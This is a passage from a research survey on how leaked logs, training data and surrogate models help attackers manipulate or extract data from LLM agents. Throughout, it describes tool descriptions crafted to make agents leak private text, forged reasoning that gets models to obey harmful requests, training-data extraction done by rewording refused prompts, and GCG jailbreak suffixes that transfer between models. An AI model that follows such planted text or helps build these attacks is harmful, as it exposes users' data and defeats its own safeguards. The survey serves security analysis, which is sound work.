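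Earlier attacks could make an agent choose a malicious tool, but they didn't control what the agent put in the tool's arguments. Jia and colleagues trained a small language model to write tool names and descriptions that make the agent choose the tool and include private text in its arguments. The descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the agent's work and imply that it needs the private text to function correctly. Because they don't order the agent to reveal anything, they are harder for a scanner to recognise.

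The training used a copy of the agent and 800 simulated users. Each candidate description received a score of 0 if the agent didn't choose the tool. If it did, the score for stealing a request or a conversation was:

score = 1 + ½ × similarity + ½ × length match

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn the stolen text into the original) / (length of the longer text)

The length match rewards stolen text that is about as long as the original. The training ran for 300 rounds with 512 candidates each, or about 150,000 trials, all on the attacker's own copy. A victim would therefore have seen none of the failed attempts.

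Jia and colleagues then tested the tool on 200 new simulated users. In the table, accuracy means word-for-word similarity (1 is identical) for the first two rows, and the share of tool names recovered for the third. The "overall" columns multiply the accuracy by how often the agent chose the tool, which counts every failure to choose it as zero:

| What the attacker wants | Agent chose the tool | Accuracy when it did | Overall | Best earlier attack, overall |
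|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 92% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Conversation history | 89% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| List of installed tools | 86% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The tool nearly always got the request intact and recovered most of the conversation. But GPT-4o had invented the conversations, and each was only three exchanges long. An agent might copy a real conversation of fifty messages less accurately. Jia and colleagues say stolen context could help an attacker write targeted attacks or identify valuable tools to exploit, but they measure only the theft.

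The planted memo in the study by Dong and colleagues caused models to include customers' personal details in calls to a legitimate tool, so the tool doesn't have to be malicious. This happened in 21% to 75% of sessions, depending on the model. When a model disclosed any of the four protected details, it disclosed an average of 3.25 of them.

Stricter privacy instructions reduced disclosure, but they helped some models much more than others. Across all five models, the disclosure rate fell from 67% with the weakest instructions to 27% with the strictest. Under the strictest instructions, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing in 12 sessions, while the three Claude models still disclosed details in 8 of 18. These samples are small. Dong and colleagues propose software that checks each tool call before it runs, using rules about which details may go to which destination and for what purpose.

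An attacker who uses this method also needs somewhere to read the customer's data. If the legitimate tool belongs to the operator, the data may end up in another internal log, where the attacker can't use it unless that log leaks too.

### Examples of what the system accepts

The evidence that logs help with manipulation comes from experiments with similar material. None of the studies above gave an attacker a deployment's stolen logs and measured how much the attack success rate rose.

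The closest evidence on what conversation logs give an attacker comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched public collections of chat logs for jailbreak tactics that ordinary users, not hired testers, had tried. They grouped the tactics into about 5,700 types, then had a model combine several tactics into new attacks. They reported up to 4.6 times more diverse and successful attacks than earlier methods produced.

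This shows that logs contain tactics worth copying, but not that a company's private logs are worth stealing, because the conversations were public and many of the tactics worked on more than one model. Testing that would require comparing an attacker who has the target's own logs with one who has the same number of public conversations. A ready-made collection may also be becoming less useful, since the stronger attacking model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* gained less from one.

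Private logs might still give an attacker one advantage by showing what worked on this particular system. Suppose the invented bank has stored 100,000 conversations, one in 1,000 contains an attempt to manipulate the agent, and 5% of those attempts succeed. The log then holds 100 attempts, of which five worked. An attacker without the log would need about 100 tries to find five successes at that rate, and the bank might notice. Someone with the log can read the five successful attempts without sending the bank any messages. The examples lose their value once the bank fixes the weakness or changes the model.

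Ordinary conversations could be just as informative. A log would show how often the bank's agent asks hospital patients for proof when the policy doesn't require it, and which explanations it accepts. Since models don't always follow their written rules, a record of past decisions could predict an agent's behaviour better than its system prompt. An attacker could also use the logged replies to train a surrogate model.

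This use of logs is plausible but untested. The closest measurement is from the airline experiment in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, where extracts from the written policy added about 15 points to the attack's success. Logged decisions might add more than that, or they might only repeat what the policy already reveals.

### Personal details

An attacker can also learn from logs what a customer has been doing. Suppose a customer of the bank has been disputing a hotel charge. An attacker who has read the conversation could send her a letter that seems to come from the hotel, with the right dates and amount, and hide an injection in it. She would have a reason to upload the letter, and it would fit what she and the agent had already discussed.

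Correct names helped attackers only slightly in the AgentDojo tests, which gives little reason to think such details affect the model much. Details about a current dispute are more specific than a name, so they may work better, but the tests didn't include them.

Leaked details may affect the customer more than the model. An injection hidden in a letter can't succeed unless the customer gives the letter to the agent, and researchers usually skip this step in experiments by putting the injection directly into the agent's input. If a personalised letter makes the customer twice as likely to upload it, the attack succeeds twice as often even if the model is no easier to fool.

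Stolen details could also help an attacker pass an identity check. If the bank's agent asks for a date of birth and a recent payment, someone with the log may be able to answer. This is impersonation rather than a jailbreak. The agent would be following its rules, so better resistance to injections wouldn't prevent it.

### Forged reasoning

Some logs include the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues attached forged reasoning to forbidden requests, and their tests are the most direct evidence that material found in logs can make an attack work.

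A second model wrote each forgery from a few examples of the target model's reasoning. The attacker added the forgery to the harmful request and sent it only once. The tests covered 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models: two open gpt-oss models, the reasoning model o4-mini, and three versions of GPT-5.

The models complied with 60% of the requests on average with the forgery, compared with 0% to 4% without it. The rate with the forgery was above 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models. Compliance under standard jailbreaks was also 4% or below, but those figures come from OpenAI's own model documentation, not the same experiment.

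They also tried the forgery on an agent, using a web page that hid a command to upload a secret file. On its own, the command worked in at most 2% of attempts on every model except the smaller gpt-oss, where it worked in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the command, the success rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

Ye and colleagues also examined why the models accept the forgery. In a conversation about gardening, their classifier gave the model's real reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without the tags that normally mark reasoning, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text. The tags made almost no difference, so the model was identifying its reasoning by how it sounded.

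The style therefore matters a great deal to this attack, as the earlier test with reworded forgeries also showed. But an attacker may be able to learn it without a leaked log. Anyone can download the gpt-oss models and read their reasoning. Some developers of closed models return only a summary of the reasoning, even to the companies that rent the model, so the operator's logs won't contain the original text either. An attacker would then need logs from the developer or the host.

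An open model's reasoning might be a good enough example of how the same developer's closed models reason. Chang and colleagues found that the message format of OpenAI's open model worked against its closed GPT-4o, and the same could be true of reasoning style. If so, hiding its closed models' reasoning gives a developer little protection from this attack while it publishes an open model that reasons in a similar way.

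## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on?

A model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of its input. Its training data usually aren't in the input, since training only adjusts the model's weights. An outsider can test for signs that the model was trained on a particular text, try to make it reproduce text it has memorised, or look for a copy of the data elsewhere.

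### How membership inference works

Suppose a customer of the invented bank kept a transcript of her chat with a human adviser and suspects that the bank used it to fine-tune its agent. If she can see the probability the model gives each token, membership inference could help her find out.

The test starts with the model's *loss* on the transcript, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For each token, the tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it:

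loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so a low loss is a sign that the text was in the training data. The loss is an average over the text's tokens. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and one to which it assigned a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6.

The sign is weak, because some texts are easy for any model to predict, such as a standard greeting followed by the bank's opening hours. Testers therefore compare the loss with those of *reference models*, which are similar models whose training data they know. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the tester trains many reference models on random parts of a large dataset, so that some have seen the text and others haven't. This gives two groups of losses, and the tester works out which group the target's loss fits better:

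likelihood ratio = (probability of this loss if the model saw the text) / (probability of this loss if it didn't)

Suppose the losses average 2.0 for reference models that saw the transcript and 2.2 for those that didn't, and each group's losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the bank's model has a loss of 2.05, the ratio is about 2.7, so this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the bank used the transcript as if it didn't.

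Training many large models takes a lot of compute. A test that needs less compute uses one reference model that was not trained on the text, and subtracts the target model's loss on the text from the reference model's. A large positive difference means that the target predicts the text unusually well.

### Why false alarms matter

The tester chooses a threshold and calls any text that scores above it a member of the training data. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

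If a share *m* of the candidate texts are members, the chance that a flagged text really is one is:

chance = (*m* × true-positive rate) / (*m* × true-positive rate + (1 − *m*) × false-positive rate)

Suppose an outsider has 10,000 transcripts and the bank trained on 100 of them. A test with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 20 of the 100 transcripts used in training and 99 of the 9,900 that weren't. Only 20 of the 119 flagged transcripts, about 17%, were used in training. That share would be about 2% if the false-positive rate were 10%, and about 67% if it were 0.1%. Researchers therefore usually report a test's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

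They also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC reflects performance at every threshold, including ones that flag half of all non-members, so a test with a fairly high AUC may still be useless for deciding whether a single text was in the training data.

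### Test sets with a built-in clue

Many early results were inflated because the members and non-members differed in ways other than membership. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the members are Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023. A program can tell many of these apart by the events they mention. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers with no access to the model beat the best published attacks on several such test sets.

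*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that, in fairer tests, most attacks did little better than chance at telling whether a text was in the pretraining data. One likely reason is that pretraining uses an enormous amount of text and the model trains on most of it only a few times, so no single document changes the weights much.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a more careful test set from the training data of the OLMo 2 models. The developer of these models, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the data it trains them on. The researchers matched members and non-members by vocabulary, and by date and quality where they could. They also removed non-members that shared too many long phrases with the training data. A classifier that looked only at the words scored an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, so word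 choice no longer distinguished members from non-members.

Two of the 18 attacks tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One of them, which was also one of the simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. The attacks detected curated maths problems far more easily than any other kind of data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

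### How well do the tests work on large models?

Weak results might only mean that researchers used too few reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. When the target model had been trained on each text only once, as is common in pretraining, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%, so adding more would probably not have helped. The attack became more accurate when Hayes and colleagues trained one model on the same data ten times, with the AUC rising from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

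They used models that were small by current standards and trained specially for the experiment. Banaei and colleagues came closer to real conditions by repeating a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's official training. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how difficult they were for the model beforehand, and added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. As the reference, they used the official model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents, a closer match than any attacker would have.

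The main analysis used 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. The researchers added one document from each pair to the training data once. In 85% of the pairs, the added document gained more in probability than its partner. The test had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, it found only 3.8% of the documents in the training data. At that rate, if 1% of the candidate documents were in the training data, only about 4% of the flagged documents would be.

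The result was poor because training changed the model's predictions even for documents it never saw. Most of the added text came from scientific papers on arXiv, and the log-probability of other arXiv papers rose by an average of 0.042 per token. Adding a particular paper raised its own log-probability by only a further 0.023. A tester without similar papers for comparison could easily conclude that the model had seen a paper when it had only seen others like it.

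The tests work better on some documents than on others. Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document and identified 52% of the posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at the same false-positive rate. Repeated documents are also easier to detect. The test found 6% of arXiv papers that appeared once in training, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The estimates for repeated papers are each based on only about 100 pairs.

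An outsider can also pool the evidence from many documents. In this experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had also argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that the tests work on large models only when they combine several documents. A news publisher could use this method, but it would need both comparable articles that the developer could not have used and a good reference model. When Banaei and colleagues used a publicly available earlier version of OLMo 2 instead of the official twin, they needed 87 pairs.

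### Why fine-tuning data are more exposed

The data a bank uses to fine-tune a model are much easier to detect than the model's pretraining data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) attributes this to fine-tuning datasets being smaller and models training on them repeatedly. It adds that the human preference judgements developers use to align models are also vulnerable to detection.

An outsider may also have an excellent reference model, because many companies fine-tune a model that anyone can download. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with the original. They look only at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. Where the guess is right, both models were usually confident already, so fine-tuning has changed little. At the wrong guesses,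 fine-tuning on a text still tends to raise the probability of the correct token, even if another token remains more likely. Their score is:

score = (total increase in the log-probability of the correct tokens) / (total decrease)

If fine-tuning raised some of these log-probabilities by a total of 12 and lowered others by a total of 4, the score is 3. The tester needs to run the text through each model only once.

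The test's success depended heavily on how the developer had fine-tuned the model. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. On the same collection of news articles, the test detected 99.0% of the training passages in a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and 17.6% in a version trained with LoRA. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%.

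The table puts these results beside those for OLMo 2. All the detection rates are at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the last column applies the earlier formula to a set of candidates of which 1% are members:

| Model and training text | Members detected | Flagged texts that are members |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, documents seen once | 3.8% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, arXiv papers seen eight times | 79% | 44% |
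| Llama 2 7B, news articles, LoRA | 17.6% | 15% |
| Llama 2 7B, news articles, full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 50% |

Even the test that found nearly every text in the training data would be wrong about half of the texts it flagged. An outsider who already had good reason to think a particular transcript was used in training could be much more confident in a positive result.

These tests need the probability of every token, which an attacker can get from a downloadable model or some developer interfaces, but not from the chat window in the bank's app, which shows only the reply. The result is also only a yes or no on whether the model was trained on a text the attacker already has. That can harm a customer's privacy, for example by revealing that she once discussed a debt with the bank, but it does little to help an attacker manipulate the agent.

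### Getting a model to reproduce its training text

*Training data extraction* would be more useful to an attacker, because it can produce text they don't already have. In a common version, the attacker gives the model the beginning of a document and asks it to continue.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues describe how they extracted text from books using four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers randomly changed the spelling and layout of the instruction until one version worked. This took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

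In their best runs on the first Harry Potter book, researchers recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. These figures count only long passages that match the book almost exactly, so they are strong evidence of memorisation. They also show that keeping a model's weights private doesn't reliably protect what it has memorised.

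The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, but most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. They had mainly chosen books that an open model was already known to have memorised well. A private transcript that appeared a few times in the training data would probably be harder to recover than a famous novel, since earlier studies have found that models reproduce duplicated text more often.

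A successful membership test doesn't mean that an attacker can extract the text, either. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 of which were, and estimated how hard it would be to make the model continue each one correctly from its first 50 tokens. For the easiest of those 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or about a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt.

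### Extracting data used to shape a model's behaviour

An attacker who wants to manipulate a model may be more interested in the examples that taught it how to answer and when to refuse. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a way to get text similar to these examples without knowing how any of them begins. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and the model wrote a user's question and then an answer. Developers add these markers in the later stages of training, so the model has learned to associate them with the examples from those stages.

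The researchers generated a million such texts and compared them with the 939,000 examples in one part of OLMo 2's training data. Very few were nearly identical in wording to a training example, but many more were close in meaning, as measured by a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. One text reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed some of the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. Its wording was only 70% similar to the original, though most people would recognise it as the same problem.

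Similarity of meaning is a looser standard, and some of the matches may be coincidences, because with so many training examples, a new question about a common topic will often resemble one of them. When the researchers gave the model only a general start-of-text marker, without the user marker, the average similarity to the nearest example was still 0.857, compared with 0.892 with both markers. Comparing the generated texts with similar examples that the model was not trained on would show how many close matches arise by chance.

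The extracted data were still useful for training. Barbero and colleagues filtered the generated texts with another model and used about 930,000 of them to train a version of OLMo 2 7B. It scored 78% on a school maths test, compared with 74% for a version trained on the original examples. The two scored nearly the same on general knowledge, but the version trained on extracted data scored only 50% on following instructions, compared with 66%. An attacker could therefore recover much of what the data taught the model without recovering the examples exactly, although some skills were missing.

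This attack works directly only when the user can control the markers. With a closed model, the surrounding software normally adds them, so an attacker would have to find a way to imitate them. The forged message formats described earlier suggest that this is sometimes possible, but Barbero and colleagues didn't test it.

Other methods aim to work from the model's replies alone. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to write requests that make another reveal its training data. During practice, the attacking model gets a higher reward when a reply is closer to the real training text. The attacker therefore needs some known training text to practise on, which is easier to get for well-known public datasets than for a bank's private transcripts.

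The developer of an open model could set it up to leak private queries that others later use to fine-tune it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) considers a developer who, before releasing a model, trains it to repeat its training queries when given a special instruction. If a company later fine-tunes the model on private queries, the developer can use that instruction to recover them. Under ideal conditions, this recovered 94.9% of the private queries from a model with 32 billion parameters. That figure is an upper limit because the attacker already knew the opening word of every query and how many queries began with each word. Companies still have a reason to care who made the model they fine-tune.

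### The document on Claude's character

The best-known extraction of this kind of material from a commercial product was almost accidental. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) recounts that Richard Weiss was extracting Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day of its release when the output included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss suspected that the section was hallucinated, but when he generated the response ten more times, the only change was one missing parenthesis. He eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens that described Claude's values and character.

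The JustAsk results showed that consistency alone is weak evidence, but a text this long would probably vary more if the model were inventing it. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) also quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic as confirming that the text was "based on a real document" and that "we did train Claude on it".

The model's weights stored enough of the document during training for a user to recover long passages through ordinary conversation. The document wasn't part of the system prompt, so keeping it out of the model's input would not have protected it. Someone trying to extract a system prompt can therefore get training data instead, and may be unable to tell which they have.

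In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document, which it calls a constitution. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is over 35,000 tokens long, more than twice the length of the text Weiss recovered. The extraction may have missed a large part of the document, or Anthropic may have expanded it in the meantime. Publishing it suggests that Anthropic didn't depend on secrecy to keep people from misusing it.

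### Leaks from contractors and suppliers

AI developers hire other companies to write training examples and grade models' answers. The people who do this work need readable instructions, and several sets of those instructions have become public without anyone attacking a model.

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest of these suppliers, was managing confidential projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document Practices* describes thousands of pages in 85 documents, with instructions, training data and other project material for Google, Meta and xAI. The documents included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, so a stranger could have influenced the training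 by changing the instructions that contractors were following.

Two leaks that year involved Surge AI, whose contractors help train models such as Anthropic's Claude. One was a spreadsheet of websites that contractors should use or avoid when helping Claude write better answers. It stayed in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider reported the problem, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The other was a set of safety guidelines that the magazine Inc. obtained. Futurism reports that they covered medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, and that Surge had last updated them in July 2024.

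Guidelines like these could show an attacker where a developer draws the line between acceptable and forbidden answers. They predict what the model will do less reliably, because contractors may apply them inconsistently, the developer combines the contractors' work with other training data, and the model may not learn the rules exactly. They also go out of date, as developers have released many new models since July 2024 and may have trained them under different rules.

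The largest known breach of a training-data supplier happened in 2026 at Mercor, which recruits experts to help train models and has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program for connecting applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

The Next Web (2026), citing court filings and the hackers' claims, reports that hackers stole about four terabytes of data from Mercor. This reportedly included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) also lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers,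 and reports at least seven class-action lawsuits.

It is less clear how much training material the attackers took. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic, Confirms Data Breach* (Alger, 2026) reports that samples on a leak site contained information from Slack, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* mentions unconfirmed reports that the attackers may also have obtained customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects. If those reports are right, the attackers could read in full the kind of material that someone with access only to the model would have to recover in fragments.

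## Do attacks built on a copy work on the real system?

An attacker who has an operator's training examples or logged replies can use them to train a copy of the operator's model. Suppose the invented bank's conversation logs leak. The attacker downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on the customers' questions and the agent's replies until it answers much as the agent does. The attacker then searches for an attack that works on the copy, so the bank sees only the finished attack.

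The surrogate is useful because the attacker has its weights and can calculate how each change to a message would affect the answer. Most of the experiments below use a search method called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a forbidden request, and changes the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". Testing every token in every position would take too long, so GCG, like the prompt-stealing attack PLeak, uses gradients to estimate the effect of each swap:

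estimated change in loss = (new token's vector − old token's vector) · gradient

The loss falls as the agreeable opening becomes more likely, and the vectors are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens inside the model. The program runs the model on the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, so a single search could test 256,000 versions of a suffix.

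### From translation services to chatbots

Papernot and colleagues reported in 2016 that inputs designed to fool one model can also fool another. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, used this to attack the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent the services ordinary sentences and trained their own models on the translations that came back. Their English-German imitations scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. They estimated that the training data could cost as little as $10.

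They then looked for attacks that worked on the imitations and tried them on the real services. In one attack, changing 100°F to 102°F in a plea for help made Google give the temperature as 22°C in its German translation. In another, a nonsense phrase made Bing leave out the phrase and everything after it. These examples show that attacks built on a copy can work on the real service, but not how often they do.

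Wallace and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know the original model's training sentences, using translation models they had trained themselves. An imitator trained on the same sentences as the original produced translations that matched the original's with a BLEU score of 69.7. An imitator trained on European Parliament debates instead of the original's TED talks scored 67.7, with three times as much data. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting weights matched each other with a score of only 62.1, so even the imitator trained on different sentences was a close copy. Knowing the original's sentences mainly reduced the number of queries needed. The test did not measure whether attacks built on the imitators worked on the original.

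In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial chatbots. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) recounts that the suffixes jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. They worked far better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. One explanation is that the search used Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Vicuna may have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses along with its way of answering. If that is right, logged replies are dangerous because anyone who has them can train a similar surrogate.

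### Copying GPT-3.5 Turbo

A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Mu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 20,000 questions, nearly all of them harmless, and fine-tuned five open models on its replies. They used GCG to find suffixes for 50 harmful requests on each surrogate. They tried three suffixes per request on GPT-3.5 Turbo and counted a success if any of them worked:

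| Surrogate | Fine-tuning data | Success on the surrogate | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies | 96% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Alpaca's own answers | 100% | 50% |
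| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna had already been trained twice on replies from OpenAI's chatbots, but the suffixes found using it never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on a target's replies is therefore not enough to make a good surrogate. This doesn't settle what happened in 2023, because Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on more than one model at once, and OpenAI may have made GPT-3.5 Turbo harder to attack since then.

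Mu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0% to 92% with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The starting figure was 0% because GCG couldn't jailbreak the surrogate itself before fine-tuning, so there was no working attack to transfer. Part of the improvement probably came from fine-tuning weakening the surrogate's safeguards, which can happen even when the examples are harmless.

The row with 50% is a better baseline. Mu and colleagues describe its data only as a subset of Alpaca, the public dataset that supplied their questions, which suggests that the surrogate learned from Alpaca's own answers. If so, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies added 42 percentage points, or 21 of the 50 requests. The comparison is still imperfect, because Alpaca's answers came from an older OpenAI model and may have taught the surrogate some of the same behavior.

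The success rate also depends on how replies are scored. The 92% figure comes from a model that classifies replies as harmful or safe. A simpler test that looks for stock refusal phrases gave 52%.

The method was much less effective against the newer GPT-4o mini. GCG succeeded on at most 4% of requests with any surrogate. Using 20,000 replies raised the success rate of AutoDAN, which repeatedly modifies jailbreaks written by people, from 30% to 50%. On a second set of more specific and realistic requests, the rate rose only from 3% to 5%.

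When the method works, it is hard for an operator to notice. PAIR, an attack that improves its messages by testing them on the target, succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a detector flagged an average of 27.4 messages per request. AutoDAN, using a surrogate trained on only 1,000 replies, succeeded on 80%, with an average of 1.5 messages flagged per request.

A leaked log would save the attacker from collecting those 1,000 replies, but that would help only a little, because anyone could have asked those ordinary questions. The log might matter more if an operator strictly limited messages per customer, or if the attacker needed to see how the agent talks to customers who have passed an identity check.

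### Similar internal representations

Two models can share a weakness because they process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this similarity in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal activity that each prompt produced. For every prompt, they found the 100 others that produced the most similar activity. Two models count as similar if they group the same prompts together:

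similarity = (neighbouring pairs found in both models) / (neighbouring pairs found in either model)

Angell and colleagues also tested 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests, with ten replies from each model to each attack. They calculated how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once on another. The prediction was always good for pairs of models with high similarity, but it was also good for some pairs with low similarity, so a model that differs from others isn't necessarily safe from attacks built on them.

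Similar models often have the same developer and much of the same training data, which could explain the pattern even if their internal activity plays no role. Angell and colleagues therefore made some models more similar through *distillation*, training one model (the student) to imitate the output of another (the target). The two models came from different families, and the student was trained on the target's replies to 52,000 harmless requests. To keep the student's safeguards in place, they also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests, which Mu and colleagues didn't do.

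The student became more similar to the target in all three pairs tested. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, when a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters learned from a Gemma model with 27 billion. Jailbreaks that worked well on the student then succeeded more often on the target, whether they came from the existing collection or were suffixes that GCG had found on the student.

An attacker could therefore improve a surrogate with a log of ordinary conversations, even if the log contains no successful jailbreaks. The log may not have to come from the target. Training another student on a third model's replies to the same requests would show how much of the improvement depended on the target's replies.

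Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on filters outside the model, which a surrogate trained on replies won't reproduce.

### Weaknesses inherited from a public model

Many operators fine-tune a model that anyone can download, so an attacker can get a good surrogate without any leak. To test this, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five datasets, covering general instructions, programming and maths, and treated the fine-tuned models as private targets. The attacker knew which public model the target came from but couldn't send the target any messages before the final attack.

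The simplest approach is to find a suffix on the public model and hope that it survives fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues improved on it with a method called Probe-Guided Projection (PGP). The attacker first fine-tunes the public model on several unrelated tasks and checks which jailbreaks still work on these versions. A simple classifier then learns to predict this from the public model's internal activity. For Llama 2 7B, it was right about 75% of the time in the deeper layers. Finally, the attacker searches for a suffix with a high score:

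score = progress towards jailbreaking the public model + λ × progress towards surviving fine-tuning

The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to transfer. In one test, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the attack's success from 56% to 66%.

The table shows the results on 100 harmful requests. The averages are across the eight public models, and the ranges show how much the results differed between them:

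| Attack | What the attacker has | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in another language | No model | 17% | 11–25% |
| GCG on two fixed models | Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | 13% | 1–40% |
| GCG on the public model | The target's public base | 22% | 9–40% |
| GCG on the target itself | The target's weights | 50% | 30–70% |
| PGP | The public base and fine-tuned surrogates | 76% | 63–89% |

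With GCG, an attacker who had the target's weights did 28 points better than one who had only its public base model. PGP did better without the target's weights than GCG did with them, so the better search method helped the attacker more than access to the weights. Fine-tuning evidently left many of the public model's weaknesses in place.

A shared family name doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will transfer between models. Attack suffixes built on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna succeeded 40% of the time on models derived from Llama 2 7B, but less than 1% of the time on models derived from Llama 2 13B, a larger model in the same family.

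Hiding which public model a product uses may not help much. PGP often succeeded more than 60% of the time even when the attacker built the suffix on the wrong public model, although suffixes built on Llama 2 13B succeeded only about 37% of the time on average. Tan and colleagues also cite tests that can identify the original model from a product's replies with over 90% accuracy.

These were mostly small models from 2023 and 2024. PGP still succeeded 52% to 64% of the time on two 70-billion-parameter models. But Tan and colleagues fine-tuned those only with LoRA, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

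### What does knowing the private data add?

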